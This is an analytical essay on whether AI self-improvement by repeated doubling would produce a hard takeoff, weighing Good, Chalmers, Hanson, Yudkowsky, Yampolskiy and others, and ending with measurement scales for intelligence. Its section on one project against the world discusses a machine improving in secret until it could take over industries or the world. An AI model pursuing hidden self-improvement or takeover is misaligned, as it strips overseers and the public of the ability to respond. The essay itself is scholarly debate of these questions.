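# Hard takeoff and the doubling argument: can a team of intelligence X build a system of intelligence 2X?

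## What is the doubling argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The doubling argument is an argument for a hard takeoff, in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in minutes to months, too fast for people to respond as it happens. Suppose a design team of intelligence X can build a system of intelligence 2X. That system takes over the team's work and builds a system of 4X, which builds one of 8X, and before long the machines are far more intelligent than people.

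The idea of machines that build better machines is older than the arithmetic of the doubling argument. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to it in 1949, in lectures quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He thought automata had a critical level of complexity. An automaton below that level can produce only simpler automata, while one above it can produce more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good applied a similar idea to intelligence, and philosophers still quote the version he published in 1965.

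### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion".

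The passage skips a step, because a machine might design better than people do and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that people built the first such machine, so it is among the things people can design. A better designer can produce something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine people can design, and therefore something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and the sequence continues as long as each machine builds the more intelligent one it is capable of building.

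The earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives a more concrete picture. Good imagined engineers who begin with a machine whose potential is no greater than a small lizard's. By spending many times as much, they build the equal of a human baby, and for slightly more again, the equal of the baby Newton. After educating this machine, they explain to it how it is built and have it work on a successor that is to be larger and "far more economical". By an "explosive" development, Good meant one far faster than any science had ever seen, which does not quantify the machine's intelligence. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. His dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the essay, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. These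 errors do not undermine the argument, which is about what would follow once such a machine existed.

### Self-improvement, explosion and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, it has already begun. Ord's examples include AI systems that have designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. The word "recursive" distinguishes this process from ordinary human progress, which hasn't improved the brains that produce it. Humans have accumulated knowledge for some fifty thousand years, but, as the Alignment Forum's entry on the term observes, they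 have done it with the same brains throughout.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating. In some mathematical models, intelligence even grows to infinity in finite time, but the doubling argument does not depend on growth that extreme.

Hard and soft takeoffs differ in how long they take. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead distinguishes a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days, from a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. By the LessWrong definition, a hard takeoff covers Bostrom's fast takeoff and the quicker part of his moderate one. Recursive self-improvement could go on for decades and end far above the human level without a hard takeoff.

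### The premises

Written out in steps, the doubling argument looks like this:

1. A design team of intelligence X can build a system of intelligence 2X.
2. That system can do the whole of the team's work.
3. The step repeats: the system of 2X can build one of 4X, that system can build one of 8X, and so on for many rounds.
4. The rounds do not grow longer.

Conclusion: there will be a hard takeoff.

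"X to 2X" is a schematic form of the argument, and the closest published version comes from a critic, the novelist Ramez Naam. In early 2014 he wrote two guest posts against the idea that a runaway was near, and Gwern quotes both in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. One considers an AI "2× as intelligent as the entire team that built it". The other includes a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which an entity of intelligence 1 can create an entity of intelligence 2. Naam granted the first doubling to show that a runaway need not follow. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed with him about the outcome but compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. The comparison fits the premises listed above fairly well, though each can fail while the others hold, and the failures look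 different.

If a team of intelligence X can't build anything more intelligent than X, intelligence never starts to rise, though the team may still build many useful machines about as intelligent as their makers. The exact factor of two matters less. With a gain of 10 percent a round, intelligence still rises a thousandfold, but it takes 73 rounds instead of the ten needed with doubling.

If the system is twice as intelligent as the team on some reasonable measure but cannot do every part of the team's job, people still set the pace. Suppose the machine does nine-tenths of the work instantly, and people do the last tenth as slowly as before. Each round then takes a tenth as long as it used to. That is a large gain, but it comes only once, because a more intelligent machine with the same gap in its abilities would not shorten the rounds further. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary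 of part of Bostrom's book, he expects the feedback loop to begin only after what he calls the "crossover", the point at which much of the work of improvement comes from the AI itself.

Even if the machine replaces the team completely, there may be no runaway if more intelligent minds are harder to build. "Intelligence" on Baumbart's graph means the ability to do AI research, and on one of the curves the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Suppose a designer at level 1 can build a machine at level 2, and the work a designer can do in a round is proportional to its intelligence. The level 2 machine then builds one at about 2.8, which builds one at about 3.4, and later machines approach level 4 but never reach it. Each machine is more intelligent than its designer, but there is no runaway. Naam's own example mistakenly had the level 2 machine designing a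 successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself, although a machine that outclasses the team could at least repeat what the team did. On his assumptions the figure should be about 141 percent. Naam chose the square by analogy with computational chemistry, so the curve illustrates how repetition could fail but isn't evidence that it does.

Only the fourth premise concerns time. If the first round takes a month and each later round takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. Intelligence still doubles each round, but it grows only linearly over time.

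Even if every round takes the same amount of time, the takeoff can be soft. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. All four premises are true in this case, but the takeoff is soft. The argument as people usually put it therefore needs a further assumption, that the rounds are short to begin with. To fit ten rounds into ten months, the generation time (the time one full round takes) has to be a month from the start.

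So if a laboratory's staff built a system twice as intelligent as all of them together, their success would establish only the first premise. Nobody would yet know whether that system could build one of intelligence 4X, or whether doing so would take a week or thirty years.

### "Better" and "twice"

Good did not use this arithmetic. He assumed only that each machine would be better than the last, which supports a weaker conclusion than he thought. In the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each number is larger than the one before, but none ever reaches 2. Machines could likewise keep improving forever and stay close to the human level. Good's claim that they would leave human intelligence "far behind" therefore also requires an assumption about the size of the improvements.

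The doubling version specifies how much intelligence increases at each step. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, which most people would agree leaves the starting level far behind. But this version requires intelligence to be measurable on a scale with a true zero, since "twice" has no meaning otherwise. Ord points out that even if researchers agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would remain unclear what numbers to give them. The only doubling in Good's paper is of money. He thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, then "at double the cost" the machine could show ultraintelligence. That is a guess about the effect of a larger budget, and it doesn't address what the resulting machine could build.

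In another respect, Good assumed more than he had to. His explosion begins with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, but the doubling argument needs only a machine that can design AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued for a hard takeoff since the 2000s, thinks ultraintelligence would be enough to start an explosion but is far more than necessary, according to *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper on the subject. Chalmers likewise allows that a system well below the human level overall could in principle start the process, if it were good enough at improving itself or designing successors.

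### Chalmers's version

Chalmers gives the most careful statement of the argument, which has three premises. The first is that artificial intelligence of at least human level ("AI") will exist before long. The second is that if there is AI, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+") will follow soon after. The third is that if there is AI+, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse ("AI++") will follow soon after. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", which sets aside disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate prevention.

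Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to the possibility of simulating a brain and to the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He bases the second on the way engineers improve their products. If people reach AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, extending it should yield AI+. The third premise uses Good's reasoning, which Chalmers turns into a proof by induction. He takes the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator as his unit, and supposes that each system can create a successor at least that much more intelligent than itself. Enough such steps add up to AI++. To answer the objection that equal additions might never amount to much, Chalmers suggests treating the unit as a ratio. The doubling argument is the case in which the ratio is two. The series can be finite, provided it has enough steps, perhaps a hundred,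 to reach superintelligence.

The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in design ability. He considers it the most promising target for opponents.

The induction does not specify how long each step takes. To get "soon after", Chalmers needs a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Even then, "soon after" means only within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Someone could therefore accept every step of his argument and still expect a soft takeoff.

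### Why the speed matters

A slow takeoff, lasting decades, would give governments time to respond to each development and engineers time to test somewhat stronger systems before building much stronger ones. Bostrom sees this as its advantage, according to the Alignment Forum's summary. In a takeoff lasting days, people would have only the precautions already in place when it began. Ord adds that bigger jumps from one model to the next would leave society less able to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. He does not think the danger depends on a hard takeoff, though. If AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

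The speed of self-improvement also determines how large a lead a head start gives. If two projects follow the same path three months apart, the leader is about 9 percent ahead when intelligence doubles every two years, but has eight times the intelligence of the other when it doubles every month. Ord therefore expects faster self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue about whether one small group could pull away like that. Hanson, an economist, imagines a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could make this kind of loop possible. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968,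 but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its inventions do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also expects information leaks between competitors to shrink any lead, because rivals copy what works.

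Yudkowsky answers that the cases differ in how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. That seems right, if incomplete. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but never replaced any of them, so his failure is evidence about people with better tools, and much weaker evidence about a machine that can do the whole team's work.

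## Can designers build something more intelligent than themselves, and could it replace the whole team?

People have long built machines that surpass them at particular tasks. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and soon outclassed every human player, including its developers, by playing against itself. Samuel and DeepMind's staff needed a procedure for finding good moves and a way to tell a win from a loss, but they didn't have to know the winning moves themselves.

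A harder case comes from mathematics, where Volker Strassen found a shortcut in 1969 for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Applied twice, it multiplies two four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications of single entries, where the schoolbook method takes 64. Nobody improved on that for half a century. Then DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, as Fawzi, Balog and colleagues reported in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, but the people who built AlphaTensor did not know it until the system found it.

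So there is no general rule that a product can't surpass its makers. But that isn't enough to support the doubling argument, because the argument is about the ability to design AI systems, and nobody can evaluate a design for a mind as quickly as they can score a game of checkers.

Evolution is the most extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no intelligence of its own. Chalmers concludes that people, who can plan ahead, should in principle be able to do the same much faster. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, later published, Yudkowsky roughly estimated how slowly evolution works. If two parents have sixteen children and only two live to reproduce, selection produces three bits of information in a generation. He also cites an estimate closer to one bit. Evolution had billions of years to make up for this, so it is poor evidence about speed, even though it is good evidence that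 a process need not understand what it produces. Chalmers also admits that evolution may have needed a great deal of luck, or a history too complex for engineers to duplicate.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because people can't do much to improve the method. Emulating a brain neuron by neuron is probably not extendible either. Past a certain point, a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain, although engineers might then modify the copy or run it faster. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible to him, since people can keep improving the programs or algorithms involved.

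By definition, people can improve an extendible method to get something more intelligent, so Chalmers has to show that AI will come from such a method, or from another that soon leads to one. An opponent would have to hold that improvement stops right at the human level, perhaps because nothing more intelligent is possible, every easy change from there makes things worse, or human ingenuity runs out at exactly that point. Chalmers thinks none of these very plausible, and it would indeed be odd if evolution had only recently reached the highest possible level of intelligence.

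Machine learning has supported his claim so far. Developers have extended it through many generations of systems, which have surpassed human level in chess, Go and a growing list of other tasks. But a method would count as extendible even if one extension yielded a system only 5 percent more intelligent than its designers.

### Equals and superiors

Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that even if human intelligence is enough to create its equal, it doesn't follow that either the human or the machine can improve itself without limit. Hall is concerned with unlimited improvement, but the ability to create an equal doesn't imply even the first step, which is creating something more intelligent.

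Hall calls the missing ability "universality", a level of learning ability at which a program can keep improving itself indefinitely. The evidence against it is that animals, people and programs have all failed to show it. Chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. Individual people learn quickly as children and more slowly afterwards. AI researchers had tried to build self-improving programs for half a century, and even the most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, eventually stopped making progress.

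Hall still thinks universality is possible, because of the example of science. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may get stuck in a wrong way of looking at things. But the scientific community keeps going, and over the centuries it has replaced even intuitions people are born with, such as the idea that the ground is fixed. Hall reasons that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community. This is a decent argument, but the fact that science hasn't reached a limit so far doesn't prove that there is none.

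Hall suspects that the average individual mind falls just short of universality. On his account, self-improvement takes off only when there is a community of machines at the level of research scientists, so it should come more slowly than people had imagined. He also expected delay because he thought early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well, but his point about communities doesn't depend on that prediction.

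### The impossibility arguments

Some writers doubt that software can improve itself very far at all. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, collects their reasons and adds several of his own. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.)

The boldest argument that designers cannot build something more intelligent than themselves is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites its own code and then solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy infers that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as its product. This works only if "can solve" covers everything the program could ever bring about. In that sense, a six-year-old who will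 one day learn algebra can already solve quadratic equations, and Samuel was as good at checkers as any program he could write. The proof does not refute the doubling argument, which compares what the designer can do without the successor to what the successor can do.

Another argument relies on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program that runs without input can't print a program much more complex than itself. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of successive versions grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The original program and the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits to write, are enough to specify the thousandth version. This result doesn't apply to real systems because it assumes that the program receives nothing from outside, whereas developers feed their systems enormous amounts of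 data and run experiments. It also limits only complexity, which is a poor measure of ability. For example, a very short program that searched every line of play would play perfect checkers, given enough time.

Yampolskiy also argues that if P and NP are different, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution, better results on those problems would come from more hardware, not more intelligence. That doesn't follow, because the best known method for such a problem may still be far slower than the best possible one, and finding a better method takes intelligence.

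Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem limit what a designer can prove about a successor. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a property such as high intelligence. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so a machine that reasons within such a system can't prove that a successor using the same system is reliable. These limits matter to a designer who insists on certainty, but engineers mostly test the particular program they have built and accept some risk. Löb's theorem therefore affects whether anyone can guarantee a successor's goals more than whether anyone can build the successor.

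Yampolskiy grants that programs designed for a purpose may escape Rice's theorem, and then relies on the practical difficulty of testing for intelligence above one's own. That difficulty is real, but it is smaller when answers are easier to check than to find. For example, mathematicians who had not found AlphaTensor's method could still confirm with ordinary algebra that it works.

Yampolskiy suspects that a mind may always be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and that the gap widens as the mind grows. He may be right, but this matters less because designers can improve a system without understanding it in detail. Developers keep training better large neural networks even though nobody understands in detail how they work. Computing certainly has physical limits, but as Yampolskiy acknowledges, they are far away.

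The most precise argument of this kind is a theorem in Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, which considers agents that do nothing but know things. Everything such an agent knows is true, its knowledge includes the logical consequences of what it knows, and a computer program running forever could list all of it. Alexander ranks these agents by the computable ordinals they know. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually far larger ordinals. A program stands for an ordinal if it prints only programs that stand for smaller ordinals. For example, a program that endlessly prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω. An agent knows that certain programs stand for ordinals, and its intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all of those ordinals.

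Suppose that agent A knows the code of agent B and knows that B is always truthful. A can describe a program that prints every ordinal program B recognizes. Since B makes no mistakes, every program it prints stands for a genuine ordinal, so the printing program also stands for an ordinal, one larger than all of B's. A knows this and therefore ranks above B. Alexander concludes that designers who know the code of their creation, and know that the creation is truthful about mathematics, must be more intelligent than it is. He also derives, without relying on his measure, that no endless chain of agents can exist in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because a series of ordinals can't descend forever.

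The proof is correct, but AI development doesn't meet its conditions. Developers have their systems' code, but they know that these systems sometimes state falsehoods. The measure also ignores time. Alexander's agents have unlimited time to think, so a designer gets credit for whatever a program would find, because the designer could work through every step by hand. A successor that did in an afternoon what would take its designer a thousand years could still rank lower. The result about chains excludes only endless ones, while the doubling argument needs only ten rounds. Alexander claims only that an explosion isn't inevitable. He also exempts designers who collaborate and keep parts of the code secret from each other, since none of them knows all of it.

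In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel require only that the machine understand its own design. They argue that some people will understand the design by the time such a machine exists, so a machine with the full range of human abilities should be able to understand it too. A machine that could only do housework would not qualify. They expect the explosion to start when a suitably qualified machine is put to work in an AI laboratory. It would improve its software beyond what people managed because it can connect directly to programming tools, and if the software proves too complicated, it can move to faster hardware.

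This is a reasonable answer to the squirrel argument. But researchers can understand how today's systems are designed without knowing how to double their ability. And a machine put to work in a laboratory at first adds one member to the team rather than replacing all of it.

### Matching a whole team

In the doubling argument, X is the intelligence of a whole design team. In a laboratory of a hundred specialists, a machine twice as able as the best of them at every part of the job would do the work of two people if output were proportional to ability. That is 2 percent of the laboratory's work. This may underestimate the machine, since one outstanding researcher can sometimes do what no number of ordinary ones could. Still, the argument requires a machine twice as intelligent as the team, which is far more than twice as intelligent as one researcher.

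Chalmers's version has the same gap. His AI+ has to surpass only the most intelligent individual, but no individual will build it alone. He addresses this briefly by stipulating that the series starts with an AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. When the creator is a laboratory, AI+ systems could exist for years before one is more intelligent than the whole laboratory.

One advantage a team has over an individual is breadth of knowledge. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes Anders Sandberg, who argues that as knowledge grows nobody can keep up with all of it, so a project needs many specialists and can't be smaller than a certain size. Language models have weakened this argument considerably, because a single model's training covers the published literature of nearly every field. They have done less to replace the unpublished knowledge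 of people who have worked together for years.

Replacing every AI researcher in the world with a machine would not in itself speed up progress. Suppose researchers have worked for 80 years, adding the same amount to the quality of AI software each year. They then build a machine that does as much research in a year as all of them together. In its first year, the machine adds one year's progress to the previous 80, an increase of 1.25 percent. If its research output then grows in proportion to its quality, quality doubles in about 55 years, or about 32 if the human researchers keep working too.

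The figures depend on progress having been steady. A machine that matched the researchers would at first continue at whatever pace they had already set, which would be very fast if they had been doubling the quality of AI software every year. To go faster, it would have to be better than all of them together, work faster than people can, or run in numbers that people can't match.

Corporations give some idea of what to expect from an intelligence greater than any one person's. Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says corporations most closely resemble the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organization and its computers together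 as an intelligence, despite Muehlhauser's objection that organizations are less versatile than people.

Naam made a similar comparison in the guest posts that Hertling answered, and drew the skeptical conclusion. Corporations are already more capable than any individual and work on improving themselves, but none has improved at a runaway pace. A chip company is the best example. Its thousands of engineers use computers that run on its own chips to design better ones. The chips have improved enormously over the decades, but at a pace that customers and governments could follow.

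*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky helped to found, gives the reply from his side. A company consists almost entirely of people, and it cannot rewrite the way people think. When it tries something similar, it usually ends up with more bureaucracy. It also doesn't think faster than its members, since a hundred people can't have one thought in a hundredth of the time. These differences make companies a poor guide to a machine that can redesign its own thinking, but the reply assumes that the machine can do this. A machine that understood its basic algorithms no better than executives understand their own brains would be in much the same position as the company.

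### One project against the world

Hanson sets a still higher standard, because he compares a project with everyone else on Earth. He measures capability by something like economic output. There are nearly ten billion people, so a machine that could take over the world would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, and it presumably starts out far less capable than one person. In 2008 he put the total increase at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, and he understood Yudkowsky to expect it within about a week.

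Yudkowsky did not accept the figures. He expected that bringing a machine to the critical point would take some years, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before mastering nanotechnology, the construction of devices molecule by molecule. He said his argument worked as well with a takeoff of two years as with one of a week. Hanson answered that if the machine became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

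Hall shares Hanson's doubt. In Tomasik's summary of the argument, an AI that set out to make itself a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people with all their capital and natural resources. It would do better to specialize, sell its services and buy what it needed. As Yampolskiy puts it, an AI that needs better chips should not try to compete with Intel. This seems sensible, but it doesn't stop the doubling, because the human team never made its own chips or electricity either, and a machine that takes over the team's work can go on buying them. Trade makes the machine's progress depend on its suppliers' progress. That would matter a great deal if the machine tried to take over the world, but it matters less for the next round of design.

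Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thinks it is mostly content, meaning a vast stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. New York has badly placed roads and subways, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because a city's value comes from the people already there doing particular things. Likewise, he argues, a group of humans with improved brains, alone in a forest, would lose to the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky thinks it is mainly architecture. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human ones, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. He guessed in 2011 that AI needed about ten more major insights, after which a machine could take its content from the internet. Hanson granted that something important had happened between chimpanzees and humans, probably the ability to pass on culture, but asked how many more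 changes of that size someone in a basement could find.

Large language models have proved each view partly right. Developers gave their systems much of humanity's written knowledge in months of training, roughly as Yudkowsky had suggested. But the architecture would have been worth little without that content. Large companies with huge budgets did the work, and their rivals have usually caught up with each advance before long. In 2011, Loosemore and Goertzel, who expect an intelligence explosion, had already dismissed the idea of a lone inventor, arguing that such a long and difficult project would be hard to keep secret.

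Hanson's case is strongest against the idea that a single project could leave everyone else behind, but a hard takeoff does not require that. He thought it quite likely that machines would make the whole world economy grow much faster. If dozens of companies copied one another's ideas, bought one another's products and together doubled the ability of their systems every month, that would be a hard takeoff even if no company pulled far ahead of the rest.

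## What could "twice as intelligent" mean?

The ability of AI systems can double every month only if ability is something that can double. Under most measures of intelligence, it is meaningless to say that one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Temperature is the usual example. Before thermometers, people could tell by touch that one bath was hotter than another, so they could rank baths from coldest to hottest. A measure that gives only the order is an ordinal scale. Any numbers that keep the order will do, so a bather could label three baths 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 500.

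The Celsius scale also gives distances. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, which makes Celsius an interval scale. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68, a rise of 36 percent. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, which makes it a ratio scale, on which "twice" means something. In kelvins, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5 percent, and doubling the temperature of an object at 10 degrees Celsius would mean heating it to 293 degrees Celsius.

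The claim that a team of intelligence X can build a system of intelligence 2X makes sense only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale. With an interval scale, one could still claim that each machine surpasses its designer by the same amount. With an ordinal scale, one could claim only that each machine surpasses its designer, not by how much.

### IQ and its AI counterpart

IQ is the best-known measure of human intelligence, and testers construct it from ranks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes the classical method. Testers count each person's correct answers, rank the totals, and find the place on a bell curve that matches each rank. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) at 15, so someone who outscores 84 percent of people is one standard deviation above average and gets 115, while someone who outscores about 98 percent is two above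 and gets 130.

An IQ of 200 would be 6.7 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is about one person in 76 billion. The score describes how rare the person is, and it doesn't make them twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. If testers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 500 and 1,167, a ratio of 2.3. The distances between scores are also a matter of definition. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because testers chose a bell curve, and a different curve would have changed the distances while keeping everyone's rank.

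The closest counterpart for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from about 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and about 200 models. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 88 percent is two units above it, so they are three units apart. But other S-shaped curves fit the results just as well and give different distances. The zero is arbitrary too. GPT-5 once scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150, only because Epoch changed the scale. Lewis replaced each model's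 index score with its rank and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two, so their graphs look much alike.

A single benchmark is no better as a measure of intelligence. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 mathematics problems, so a model that goes from 30 to 50 percent has solved 60 more. Vaintrob points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) that this could reflect either a broad improvement in mathematics or one new skill that 60 similar problems happened to require, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Combining benchmarks may not help much either, because they aren't independent. Vaintrob roughly estimates that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to three independent pieces of evidence.

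### Is intelligence one thing?

A better way of assigning numbers to intelligence wouldn't help if intelligence were not a single quantity. In his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that it is not. If it were, he says, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are modest. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind rather than a series of increasingly intelligent ones.

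Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of the objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. The possible goals and environments are enormously many, and a single score requires someone to decide how much each counts. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, gives a very different score. They argue that if nobody can put minds in a single order, then whatever rises on a graph of an intelligence explosion, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

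François Chollet, an AI researcher, disagrees with the common approach for another reason. According to Ord, Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and so should be measured as capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power. By that standard, a system that became twice as capable by using twice as much of every input would be no more intelligent.

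The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing center field takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so is a far better player. In the same way, a machine that was better than people at every kind of thinking would be more intelligent than people, however those kinds were weighted. This is correct, but it shows only which mind is more intelligent, not by how much, and it works only when one mind is better at everything.

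The blogger Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who ranks agents by ordinals) goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He defends intelligence as an ordinary, fuzzy concept, like strength. We can know that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Scott Alexander's grandmother without a theory of strength. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. The concept is still useful because different kinds of strength tend to go together, as do different mental abilities. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-2 on both parts of the test.

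Scott Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still, which is a small "strength explosion". The example is a good answer to the objection that an intelligence explosion is a meaningless idea, and he claims no more for it than that. But it covers only one round. A second round would need another box with stronger steroids, and whether the same person could open it would depend on how much stronger they had become and how tight the second lid was. We can't determine those amounts with only a fuzzy concept of strength.

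The objection that intelligence is not one thing also matters less to the doubling argument, which needs only a machine that can design AI systems. Such a machine could be bad at hiding acorns or comforting a child and still take over a laboratory's work. The mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect would matter if one of the weaknesses were in AI research, because the speed of progress would then still depend on people.

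### Chess, where "twice" has a meaning

Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on which of any two systems was more intelligent, that ranking would not determine what number to give each system's intelligence. This is easiest to see in chess, where there is very little dispute about who is better.

Elo ratings in chess predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The Bradley–Terry model expresses the same relationship more simply. It gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength, plus a constant.

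Doubling a player's strength therefore adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, whether the player starts as a beginner or a champion. Doubling a rating from 1500 to 3000 multiplies strength by 10 to the power of 1500/400, which is about 5,600, or twelve and a half doublings. But doubling a rating means nothing in itself. If chess officials added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, every prediction would stay the same, but the two ratings would now be 2500 and 4000, so the second would no longer be double the first.

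Elo is thus an interval scale, while strength is a ratio scale whose zero is a player who always loses to everyone. So it makes sense to say that one chess player is twice as strong as another, meaning that the first has twice the odds of beating any given opponent.

The same method could perhaps be applied to designers of AI systems, with judges comparing a human team's designs with a machine's. If the machine had twice the team's strength, its design would be better two times out of three. After ten doublings, the odds in its favor would be 1,024 to 1. This is a definite claim, but it describes how often the machine wins, not how much better its designs are. A sprinter who always beat a rival by a hundredth of a second would have infinitely greater strength in this sense.

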